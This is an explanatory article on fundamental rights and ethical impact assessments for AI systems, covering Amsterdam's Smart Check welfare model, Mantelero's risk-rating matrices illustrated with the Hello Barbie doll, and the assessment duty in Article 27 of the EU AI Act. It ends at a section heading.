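# Fundamental-Rights and Ethical Impact Assessments for AI Systems

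## What a rights impact assessment is and what came before it

A fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA, is a structured study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system may harm people's rights. An organisation carries out the assessment before it starts using the system and updates it afterwards. The rights are those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The term also refers to a specific legal duty in Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. An ethical impact assessment follows a similar procedure, but the assessors judge the system against values or principles that may go beyond what the law requires.

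Smart Check, a model that the city of Amsterdam began to design in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, is a good example of what assessors deal with. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the model computed a risk score from 15 characteristics of each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. No one lost a benefit because of a high score alone. But an investigator can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and payment may be delayed in the meantime. By a city official's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

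Assessors would first ask who a high score could hurt, including applicants and the partners and children who live on the same benefit. They would then ask which of these people's rights are at stake: privacy, if an investigator goes through their bank records; non-discrimination, if the model wrongly flags some groups more often than others; access to social assistance, if a payment stalls; and an effective remedy, if nobody can explain the score well enough for the applicant to contest it. Next, they would consider how bad the harm would be and whether the city could undo it. The city can pay arrears, for example, but it can't undo a home visit. Finally, they would ask how many applicants would be harmed, what the city will do to prevent it, and whether the gain justifies the harm that remains.

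Amsterdam and its welfare recipients disagreed on that last point. The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to a project history on openresearch.amsterdam, a website about the city's research, the council considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory, objected to the lack of democratic control, and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications. It put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the experiment. It also completed a data protection assessment and a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms, both listed in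 *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry on Smart Check.

### Fundamental rights and the people who hold them

For most purposes, "fundamental rights" is the EU's preferred term for human rights. *What are fundamental rights?*, an explainer from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), says that lawyers traditionally use "fundamental rights" when they talk about constitutions and "human rights" when they talk about international law. Where a right in the EU Charter has a counterpart in the European Convention on Human Rights, it has the same legal meaning as that counterpart, according to *Me and my rights part two fundamental or human rights* by the civil liberties group Liberties.

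The Charter has 54 articles, and the EU and its member states must respect them when they act within EU law, as FRA's *Why is the Charter of Fundamental Rights so important?* explains. Some articles clearly bear on AI, such as those on privacy (Article 7), the protection of personal data (Article 8) and non-discrimination (Article 21). Others, such as the right to education (Article 14), are easier to overlook. The Charter is not primarily addressed to private banks or employers, which is one reason further legislation is needed to make companies examine how their software affects Charter rights.

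A rights-holder is anyone whose rights the system may affect, whether or not that person uses it. City employees used Smart Check, but the rights-holders were the people who applied for welfare, most of whom would never see the software. A test of whether users find a system accurate and convenient can therefore miss the effects on rights-holders that a rights assessment is meant to examine.

### Two older kinds of assessment

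The human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is the older of the FRIA's two predecessors. It is used mainly in multinational business, and its main reference is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should identify, assess and mitigate actual and potential harm to human rights from its operations, products or services. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a course for civil society groups from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, traces the reasoning behind the FRIA to this practice. The principles are not a treaty, and they legally bind companies only where national legislatures have written them into law. Governments also use HRIAs to examine draft legislation, but FRA concluded in 2025 that their use in EU lawmaking remains uneven and often superficial.

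Companies have often commissioned an HRIA only after a scandal. Facebook published one on its role in Myanmar in November 2018, after UN investigators had criticised the platform's part in spreading hatred against the Rohingya minority. At that stage, assessors can at least interview people who were harmed. If they work before a system's first use, they have to predict the harm, usually from test data and experience with similar systems, but they can still change the design or advise against using the system.

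The other precursor came from privacy law. Organisations had carried out privacy impact assessments for years, mostly without a legal duty, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made a version of them compulsory in 2018. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people. The controller, meaning the public body or company that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out the DPIA. A data protection authority can fine a controller that fails to do so.

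A DPIA formally covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, but ECNL observes that in practice it tends to concentrate on privacy and data protection. A FRIA covers all the Charter rights, including harm unrelated to personal data. When an organisation must do both, ECNL advises it to use the FRIA for the wider effects and not repeat the privacy analysis. The FRIA takes its timing and legal force from the DPIA, and takes its breadth of rights and its practice of talking to those affected from the HRIA.

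### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

For most of the 2010s and into the 2020s, organisations that wanted to use AI responsibly had mainly ethical principles to guide them, such as the Principles on Artificial Intelligence that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 2019. These documents set expectations, but they were voluntary and provided little accountability. Meanwhile, scandals were accumulating, including one in the Netherlands, where it emerged in 2019 that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefits fraud. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The chapter *Fundamental rights impact assessment* in an FRA report recounts that by 2020 international organisations, academics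 and civil society groups were calling for rights assessments of AI. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers wanted states to carry them out before buying a system, during its development and at regular points in its use.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The Act is risk-based, so the duties grow with the danger of the use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, requires transparency for some limited-risk systems, and leaves most others alone. Most of its rules cover high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law. The rest have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic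 processes. A model that helps a city decide whose welfare application to investigate would most likely count as high-risk.

Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. This worries FRA because, in the interviews for its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about its classification.

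The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software firm that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and the employer that screens candidates with it is a deployer. Amsterdam, which built Smart Check in house for its own staff, would have been both. Providers of high-risk systems must consider fundamental rights in their general risk management, while certain deployers must carry out the FRIA, because much of the danger depends on where and on whom the system is used.

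None of this binds users of Annex III systems yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act is too demanding on high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has mainly given itself more time.

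### The steps of an assessment

ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights divide a FRIA into planning and scoping, impact analysis and mitigation, a decision on deployment with a public report, and monitoring and review. Consultation with affected groups continues throughout. Other methods divide the process differently, but most include scoping, risk analysis, mitigation and review. Amsterdam's project went through a version of each step, and the city released enough data for outsiders to follow what happened.

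Scoping means describing the system, its purpose, the origin of its data, the decisions it will influence and the people it will affect. It also means deciding who will do the assessment and whom they will consult. The origin of the data matters because a model trained on an unrepresentative sample may well flag too many people. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. More than half the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

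In the risk analysis, the assessors consider which rights the system could harm, and how likely and serious each harm is. This takes judgement. For example, Smart Check's first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, which looks like the reverse. Both calculations are correct. When groups differ in how often their applications actually need investigation, a model generally cannot equalise both error rates. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it cared most about the burden of needless investigations.

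Mitigation can change the system or the organisation around it. Amsterdam reweighted the training cases until the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western nationals at almost the same rate, but this widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city also had an employee check every flag before an investigation began, and trained staff not to trust the model too readily. The risk that remains after such measures is called residual risk, and the organisation has to decide whether it can justify using the system despite it.

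Review is necessary because the analysis may be wrong. When Amsterdam tried the adjusted model on live applications in 2023, it was biased in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also found that there were more investigations than before, and that the share that were warranted hardly improved. The history on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, reporting fewer false alarms, better performance than the old method, and an inconclusive bias analysis. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it uses detailed error counts supplied by the city, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. The alderman for social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. The Algorithm Register now marks Smart Check as out of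 use, but its entry, last changed by the city in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than city staff.

### Raising awareness and estimating risk

Assessors can follow all these steps and still produce quite different assessments, depending on the tool they use. Some tools are essentially questionnaires, in which the team discusses questions such as "Could the system treat some groups worse than others?" or "How can a person object to the outcome?" and writes down its answers. These tools aim to raise awareness, and FRA's 2025 report, which drew on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five EU countries, shows the need for it. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way; they looked mostly at data protection, technical matters and legal or business risks. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education,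 and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A simple list of rights with an example of each would have helped these people, and some of them asked for such templates.

A questionnaire usually doesn't measure how serious each risk is. Suppose Amsterdam's officials had answered that Smart Check might disadvantage migrants and might intrude on privacy. They would still not know which problem to tackle first, or whether a safeguard had reduced either risk enough to go ahead.

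A risk-estimating method is meant to fill this gap. For each right, the assessors rate the likelihood and severity of the harm against written criteria, and a fixed rule combines the two ratings into a risk level, such as low, medium, high or very high. They then rate the harm again with the safeguards in place. If the safeguards lower the risk of discrimination from high to medium, somebody must decide whether to accept the medium residual risk. An outsider who disagrees with the result can point to the rating that seems wrong.

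The levels are judgements, even when they look precise. Test data can support a rating of likelihood, but no dataset can determine how serious an unannounced home visit is for someone who depends on the benefit. The evidence on likelihood is also sometimes unreliable. An assessor rating Smart Check's risk of discrimination between the adjustment and the pilot could have cited reassuring figures, which the pilot then contradicted.

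Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, would have objected even if the figures had been better. He said the city had used every tool of responsible AI, including a human rights assessment, and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government may judge people's future conduct from data about the past at all, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. ECNL's criteria for a strong FRIA allow for this kind of challenge, since under them assessors should discuss less intrusive options, including using no AI, and explain their choice.

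## Mantelero's method for assessing the impact of AI on rights

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed several versions of a method for estimating risk since 2018. Experts give four ratings to the possible harm to each right, and three tables convert those ratings into a level of risk. The tables are easy to apply, but the ratings depend on the experts' judgement, so another group might rate the same system differently.

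Mantelero (2018), in *AI and Big Data*, started from the shortcomings of data protection assessments. He wanted organisations to look beyond the quality and security of their data and consider the effects on fundamental rights and on a community's social and ethical values. He thought the existing models either focused too narrowly on data processing or were too long and detailed for judging a particular use of data. He proposed a human rights, ethical and social impact assessment (HRESIA), which organisations would use to assess themselves.

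Mantelero then developed the human rights part of his method with Samantha Esposito. In *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)* (2021), they sought a more measurable estimate of risk, because proposals for regulating AI had begun to rely on risk thresholds. They also tried the method on case studies. In his open-access book *Beyond Data* (2022), Mantelero combined this part with the ethical and social ones. He adapted the rights assessment to the AI Act in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

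Older human rights assessments suited large projects tied to one place. The assessment of the Bisha mine in Eritrea, for instance, ran from July 2013 until the final report in February 2014. Mantelero expects most AI projects to be much smaller, often the work of small firms, though each may affect thousands of people. His version is therefore shorter. It also takes place before launch and grades the risks, whereas traditional reports often describe problems and recommend remedies without grading them.

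### Why the method starts with rights

Mantelero has four objections to using AI ethics guidelines as the basis for regulation.

The first problem with presenting legal requirements as ethical principles is uncertainty about what is binding. Guidelines commonly list safety, privacy and non-discrimination as ethical principles, although laws already require all three. A company that mistakes product safety for an ethical aspiration may overlook a legal duty. The confusion also favours self-regulation, because a company has more flexibility under its own code of ethics than under a statute.

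Ethical theories also vary. A consequentialist judges actions by their results, and may approve of a system that a deontologist would reject because deontologists think some duties hold whatever the results. Two developers could therefore each follow a respectable theory and build incompatible products. Mantelero's third objection is that ethical values depend on context and differ between societies and between groups within a society.

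Mantelero's last objection is to the "transplant" of values from one field to another. His example is the institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on human subjects. For a long time, the outlook of medical science dominated the values these boards applied. Mantelero fears that people who write AI guidelines will make the same mistake if they treat data ethics as an extension of principles from other fields.

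Human rights law has some of these problems too. Mantelero concedes that countries apply the same right differently and that judges draw on ethical values when they weigh one right against another. But judges work from charters, earlier decisions and legal doctrine, which limit disagreement. His case against ethics is strongest on uncertainty, because ethical guidelines can obscure existing duties. Rights also have an advantage over ethics on heterogeneity and context, but it is only one of degree.

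Mantelero still wants ethics to be considered. A city could solve every legal problem raised by a plan to fill a district with sensors, and the residents might still not want to live there. People may also object to letting AI decide who gets into university or intensive care, even if no court would stop it. Under HRESIA, experts address such questions in a further assessment, where they find out what values the community holds and compare the system with them. Mantelero draws lessons on how to set up these expert committees from ethics committees in hospitals, research and clinical trials, and from corporate AI ethics boards. He wants the people concerned to take part in the decision along with the experts.

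He is less impressed by the committees that policymakers appointed to write AI ethics guidelines. He observes that their conclusions depend on who selects the members, how long they have to deliberate and who drafts the text, and he finds that many of their documents contain little theory. A HRESIA committee could have the same problems, particularly if the company under assessment chose its members.

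### Scoping, and whether to use AI at all

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* divides the procedure into three blocks. Assessors first plan the work, define its scope and identify the risks. They then analyse the risks, and finally manage them and review the result.

Most of the first block is desk research. The team describes the system and the people it affects, and lists the countries where people will use it and the organisations responsible, including suppliers. It also looks up which laws apply and what courts and regulators have decided in similar cases, and checks which safeguards already exist. Mantelero provides a list of questions but expects teams to add their own for each project. He cites the argument that open-ended questions work better than a fixed list, because a list covers only the problems its author foresaw.

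The first block of the 2024 version also includes the question of whether AI is needed. In the book, Mantelero called the question of whether AI is desirable "Question Zero" and raised it in connection with large public projects. It makes sense to ask this early, because the later steps lead a team to improve its design, and a team busy doing that is unlikely to abandon it. An objection like Hans de Zwart's to Smart Check belongs at this stage. But a team that already has a budget and a contract has an obvious reason to answer that AI is necessary.

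Sometimes the assessors know too little to rate the risks. Mantelero gives the example of facial recognition, whose effects on society were still hard to foresee when he wrote. In such cases he recommends precaution, which may mean banning or restricting use. Developers can continue their research, and if they come to understand the risks well enough, assessors can rate them.

### Four ratings for each right

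In the second block, the experts take one right at a time. They estimate the likelihood of harm from its probability and exposure, meaning how much of the population at risk it could reach. They estimate severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort people would need to overcome and reverse it. Harm here means an unlawful restriction of a right, whether or not anyone suffers material damage. Mantelero defines the four levels of each variable roughly as follows.

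| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm is improbable or highly improbable | Few or very few of the people identified | Minor harm to the exercise of a right | No real problem, e.g. time spent correcting data |
| Medium | Harm may occur | Some of them | Significant harm | A few difficulties, e.g. extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | There is a high probability of harm | The majority | Serious harm | Serious difficulties, e.g. economic loss or worse health |
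| Very high | Harm is highly likely | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible harm | Recovery may be impossible, e.g. long-term illness or death |

Mantelero chose four levels because assessors are tempted to put everything in the middle when a scale has a midpoint. With four, they have to choose the lower or upper half.

The gravity of a harm can differ from the effort needed to overcome it. An unannounced home visit may be a serious intrusion even if the person needs little help to get over it. An official might easily correct a wrongly delayed benefit, but the delay might still push a family into debt that takes years to pay off. By rating both gravity and effort, the assessors avoid treating a harm as trivial merely because an official can reverse the decision.

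Mantelero describes exposure as the potential number of people at risk, but the levels refer to a share of the population identified during scoping. A system that could harm 1% of ten million users therefore has low exposure, although that is 100,000 people, while one that could harm nearly everyone in a group of 50 has very high exposure. Using a share protects small groups, whose problems would be overlooked in a simple count. But it also means that a team can change the rating by defining the population more widely or narrowly.

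### From ratings to a level of risk

A matrix then combines probability and exposure into likelihood. In the book, each cell contains a score.

| Exposure | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability | Very high probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| High | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Very high | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

Another matrix does the same for severity.

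| Effort | Low gravity | Medium gravity | High gravity | Very high gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| High | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Very high | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The scores rank the combinations of ratings so that Mantelero can sort them into low, medium, high and very high. They are neither sums nor products of the ratings, since two medium ratings score 3. The ranking gives slightly more weight to probability than to exposure, and to gravity than to effort. For example, very high gravity with low effort scores 6, while low gravity with very high effort scores 5. A third matrix combines the resulting levels of likelihood and severity into an overall level of risk for that right.

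Mantelero called the scale in the first two matrices cardinal, but the distances between its numbers are not meaningful, as that term requires. Nobody has shown that a harm scoring 12 is four times as likely as one scoring 3. The 2024 version uses labels instead of numbers. This fits his own view that experts seldom have measurable variables, so they can place the impact on a right within a range but cannot measure it precisely. Readers are also less likely to do arithmetic with labels.

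In his book, Mantelero allows assessors to modify the likelihood matrix to suit the system or reflect feedback from experts and the people affected. This makes the method more adaptable, but the same ratings can lead to different levels of risk if two teams use different matrices. Anyone comparing their assessments would have to check the matrices as well as the ratings.

### The talking doll

Mantelero imagines how an assessment might have gone while Mattel was still designing Hello Barbie, a doll launched in 2015 that could hold a conversation over Wi-Fi. A child held down a button on the doll's belt buckle and spoke. The recording went to Mattel's partner ToyTalk, whose software picked a reply from more than 8,000 lines that writers had prepared. Parents could listen to the recordings, share them or delete them. Mattel later took the doll off the market after concerns about its security.

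The rights-holders are the children, their parents, and others who might talk to the doll, such as friends. Mantelero examines three groups of rights: privacy and data protection; freedom of thought, including parents' freedom to guide their children; and psychological and physical safety.

For privacy, he rates the probability of harm as high, because children talk to the doll at length with little supervision and the company keeps a lot of what they say. Exposure is very high, because the risk applies to every user. The likelihood matrix gives 12, which is very high. Gravity is high because the users are young, they may reveal sensitive things, and several companies handle the data, some of it across borders. Effort is medium, because parents can delete recordings and talk to the child. The severity matrix gives 5, which is medium. Very high likelihood and medium severity make the overall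 risk high.

The risk to freedom of thought comes from some of the doll's lines, such as "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Parents can look through a book before they buy it, but hardly any would read 8,000 lines of dialogue. However, few of the lines express values, and those that do are not very controversial. Mantelero rates probability and exposure as medium, and gravity and effort as low. This makes likelihood medium, severity low and the overall risk medium. He adds that the risk would be much higher if the doll composed its replies from web searches.

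The danger to safety is that a hacker might speak to a child through the doll. The doll was easy to hack, but Mantelero thinks few people would have a motive, so he rates the probability as medium. Exposure is low because children mostly play with the doll at home or at school, where adults are around. Gravity is medium because a hacker could only talk and the doll takes no pictures. Effort is also medium. Low likelihood and medium severity again give a medium risk.

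Privacy is therefore the priority in the assessment's third block, where the team looks for ways to reduce the risks. Mantelero would remove dialogue that invites children to disclose personal information and leave the speech functions off until a parent activates them. He would also stop staff from reviewing conversations to improve the product, keep fewer recordings, and rule out using them for marketing. For freedom of thought, he suggests a more diverse team of writers, a visual summary of the values in the dialogue, and settings that let parents change some of the content. Stronger authentication and encryption would help protect against hacking. He then rates all the risks again.

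| Right | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Severity before | Severity after | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Very high | Low or medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

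The odd entry for privacy reflects an inconsistency in the book. Mantelero's explanation reduces both probability and exposure to low, which makes the likelihood low, but his summary table lists the likelihood as medium. The overall risk is medium in either case.

Some of the changes do not show in the labels. The gravity of the harm to privacy drops from high to medium, which lowers the severity score from 5 to 3, but both scores count as medium. The security measures also make hacking less probable without changing the level of risk to safety. In the 2024 article, Mantelero uses "mitigation" only for measures that lower likelihood, so the drop in gravity would no longer count as mitigation, though the result for privacy would still be medium.

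A small disagreement can matter more for freedom of thought, where the entire reduction in risk depends on one judgement. Mantelero assumes that a more diverse team of writers, a summary of the content and some parental settings would make harm to this right improbable, although nobody had tried these measures on the doll. If another expert thought that harm "may occur" even with them, probability would stay at medium, and so would the overall risk.

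Mantelero says that the doll's history confirms his results, because parents worried most about personal data and hacking, and these concerns were the main reasons for the doll's withdrawal. But he made the assessment afterwards, when he already had the parents' complaints and the security research. The example illustrates how to apply the method, but it can't show that a team at Mattel would have reached the same ratings before the launch.

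### Keeping the rights separate

Mantelero's comparison for the doll ends with a combined level for all three rights, which falls from between medium and high to between medium and low. In the book, he had already called such averages somewhat imprecise because they treat every right as equally important. The 2024 article goes further and rules out compensation between rights, so a low risk to one right cannot offset a high risk to another.

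Suppose a system creates a very high risk of discrimination but a low risk to three other rights. If we count low as 1 and very high as 4, the average is 1.75, which is below medium. A manager would find this average reassuring, but the people who suffer discrimination gain nothing from the low risk to, for example, freedom of expression. A team could even lower the average by adding rights that the system hardly affects. The labels are also only ranks, so there is no sound basis for averaging them. For the doll, the combined result hides that the risk from hacking, which Mantelero considers the hardest problem to fix, has stayed at medium.

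Mantelero prefers a radial graph, which has a separate axis for each right. A team can plot each right's level before and after its changes and see at a glance which rights still need work.

Balancing also has to wait until the experts have assessed each right. A city has a legitimate interest in detecting welfare fraud, and the law may sometimes let that interest prevail over an applicant's privacy. But if the assessors lower their rating of the privacy impact because fraud detection is useful, readers can't tell how much privacy applicants lose. If they first rate the impact as high and then argue that the public interest justifies it, a critic can dispute the argument without disputing the rating. In the book, Mantelero puts such considerations in a separate column for "excluding factors", such as a feature that the law requires or a competing interest that the law ranks higher. This column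 is empty in the assessment of the doll.

The order matters because he leaves little room for accepting a serious risk. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, he argues that a high risk to fundamental rights is unacceptable unless the Act itself provides an exception. By that standard, Mattel could not have released the doll as first designed. After the changes, no right is at high risk, so the company would have to decide whether the remaining medium risks were tolerable, which the matrices don't settle. One of those risks was hacking, which contributed to the real doll's withdrawal.

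Assessors consider each right separately, but they sometimes have to assess several systems together. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a corporation created by three levels of Canadian government, hired Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, to plan a district full of data-driven services, covering transport, buildings, social services and citizen participation. Sidewalk Labs also proposed a trust with a five-member board to approve any collection of "urban data" in the district, but dropped the idea after criticism. An expert who rated each sensor and service separately could have found all of them acceptable. Mantelero is concerned about their combined effect, including a private company's growing role in decisions that belong to elected authorities.

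For projects on this scale, Mantelero therefore wants an additional, integrated assessment, with interviews and fieldwork closer to those of the older human rights assessments. The assessors should be external, with no legal or financial ties to anyone involved. For projects of any size, he expects the organisation to repeat the assessment during the life of the system, since its effects may change.

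### What makes an expert's "medium" reliable

In the 2024 article, Mantelero describes a FRIA as "necessarily an expert-based assessment". Templates can help, but he does not believe anyone can fully automate the judgement. This is plausible because, although a program could look up the cell for high gravity and medium effort, someone still has to decide whether a child's recorded secrets amount to a serious harm.

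Mantelero wants experts to use the decisions of courts, data protection authorities and equality bodies as benchmarks for their own. If judges have repeatedly treated a certain kind of surveillance as a serious interference with privacy, an expert who rates it as minor should explain why. Case law is much less useful for estimating probability. A judgment on one leak of children's recordings, for example, is little guide to how often such leaks will happen. To estimate this, the team needs incident records, security tests or experience with comparable products.

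Some of the written criteria are hard to apply. Probability is medium when harm "may occur" and high when there is a "high probability" of it, which hardly defines the difference. The criteria also don't specify a period, so one expert may consider the first year and another the whole life of the product. To rate gravity, experts must distinguish "significant" from "serious" harm. The criteria for effort are easier to apply because they include examples, such as extra costs or long-term illness.

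Some of the doll's ratings illustrate the problem. Mantelero rates exposure as very high for privacy because every user is at risk. He rates it as medium for freedom of thought, reasoning that most of the values the doll conveys are widely accepted. But the same children hear the doll's lines, and acceptance of the values seems to affect gravity more than it affects the number of children exposed. If exposure were rated very high here too, the likelihood score for freedom of thought would rise from 3 to 7.

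Experts could disagree even more about safety. Mantelero rates gravity and effort as medium because a hacker could only speak to the child. Yet a study he cites in a footnote lists grooming and sexual abuse among the dangers of connected toys. An expert with those crimes in mind could reasonably rate both variables very high, since long-term psychological harm is one of the method's examples of very high effort. This would raise the severity score from 3 to 12. The ratings would differ because the two experts imagined different attacks while using the same criteria, so a good assessment should describe the event it is rating.

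To address such doubts, Mantelero proposes recording how confident the experts are. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* recommends, as best practice, that assessors document whether their evidence is reliable, relevant and up to date, whether they had the right expertise for each variable, and how much they agreed.

For the doll, the assessors could have recorded strong evidence that hackers could break in but weak evidence about how many would want to. Readers would then know that the "medium" rating depended mainly on a guess about motives, not on years of incident reports. The company could have looked for better evidence or planned for a worse outcome.

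Agreement among experts is weaker support. Lawyers with similar training may overlook the same problems, and colleagues who discuss a rating may follow the most senior person. Their agreement would be more informative if each had first rated the system alone. Who hired them also matters, especially for smaller products, where the developer may well be assessing its own work.

Experts can be wrong even when they record everything properly. Smart Check's pilot contradicted earlier, reassuring test results, even though those results were recent and relevant and experts might well have agreed on them. Recording confidence makes the reasoning easier to check, but only results from actual use could have revealed that mistake. This is a strong reason to set a date for the next review before the system goes live.

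Mantelero reports that the matrices received positive feedback at expert meetings. This suggests that specialists find them usable, but it doesn't show that two groups would give the same system the same ratings. Testing that would require both groups to rate the system separately, using the same file.

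## The duty to assess in Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The law lists six elements every assessment must contain but doesn't prescribe a way to rate the risks, so a deployer could use Mantelero's matrices, another method, or none. Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the European Commission is still collecting comments on the form they will have to fill in.

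### Who must assess

Article 27 requires public bodies, such as ministries, cities and public universities, to assess almost every Annex III system they use. It also covers private organisations that provide public services. The Act doesn't define a public service, but recital 96, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private school that uses AI to mark entrance exams would probably have to do an assessment, and so would a company that uses AI to decide on a city's behalf who is eligible for social housing.

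Deployers, whatever type of organisation they are, must assess systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and systems that estimate risks or set prices for people's life and health insurance. The duty doesn't cover motor and home insurance, or systems that a bank uses only to detect financial fraud.

Critical infrastructure, one of the eight areas in Annex III, is exempt even for public bodies. It covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #6* (2024) explains. AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, is also exempt, because Article 27 refers only to Annex III systems.

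Private employers are the largest group without the duty. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. A city that sorts job applications with this software must do an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software need not, although its applicants could suffer the same discrimination. Article 26 still requires the supermarket, like any deployer of a high-risk system, to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system.

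Nobody has to do an assessment if the provider has decided that its Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk rules. The provider must register this decision in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, removed the requirement to include a short summary of the grounds. National authorities can still request the provider's full reasoning, but a city that wants to know why a product is exempt will have to ask the provider.

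### The six elements

Suppose a city wants to buy a model that selects welfare applications for investigation. The examples below show what the city might write under each element.

| Element | What the deployer must describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The model scores each new application. A caseworker reads the file of anyone above a threshold and decides whether to investigate. |
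| (b) | The period and frequency of use | Every working day for the two years of the contract |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, and partners and children who live on the same benefit |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them | The model may wrongly flag people who have moved often, including women who have left a violent partner, and they may wait weeks for money. |
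| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use | The caseworker sees which characteristics raised the score and can overrule it. |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The city suspends the scoring, pays an advance to people whose benefit it has delayed, and reviews complaints within a week. |

The list describes a use and its dangers more than it sets out a method of assessment. Element (d) contains no scale of likelihood or severity. Nothing requires the deployer to go through the Charter right by right, so a team may overlook one, such as the right to an effective remedy. Freshfields recommends that organisations quantify the effects and take steps to minimise them, which is sensible advice but goes further than the six elements.

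The list also omits Mantelero's Question Zero, whether to use AI for the task at all. The city in the example could complete all six elements without considering alternatives such as random checks or a letter reminding applicants to report changes in income. A critic like Hans de Zwart would have to raise his objection outside the assessment.

### What the Parliament wanted

The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include this duty. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* attributes it to the European Parliament, which added an assessment to its negotiating position in June 2023. The Parliament's version covered all deployers of Annex III systems, including private employers, except for critical infrastructure.

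It was also more demanding. A deployer would have had to verify that its use complied with fundamental rights law, examine risks to marginalised and vulnerable groups in particular, and consider harm to the environment. It would also have needed a detailed plan to mitigate the harms it found. If it couldn't produce one, it could not have used the system and would have had to inform the provider and the national authority. Larger deployers would also have had to seek input from representatives of the people affected.

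The Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the narrower duty in December 2023. It no longer covers most private deployers, requires a mitigation plan, or forbids deployers to go ahead without one. The loss of that ban probably matters most in practice. Suppose the city discovers before launch that its model wrongly flags women more often than men, and nobody knows how to correct this. Under the Parliament's text, it would have had to stop. Under Article 27, it can describe the problem, set up a complaints procedure and go ahead, unless another law, such as one on equal treatment, prevents it.

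### What the provider knows and the deployer doesn't

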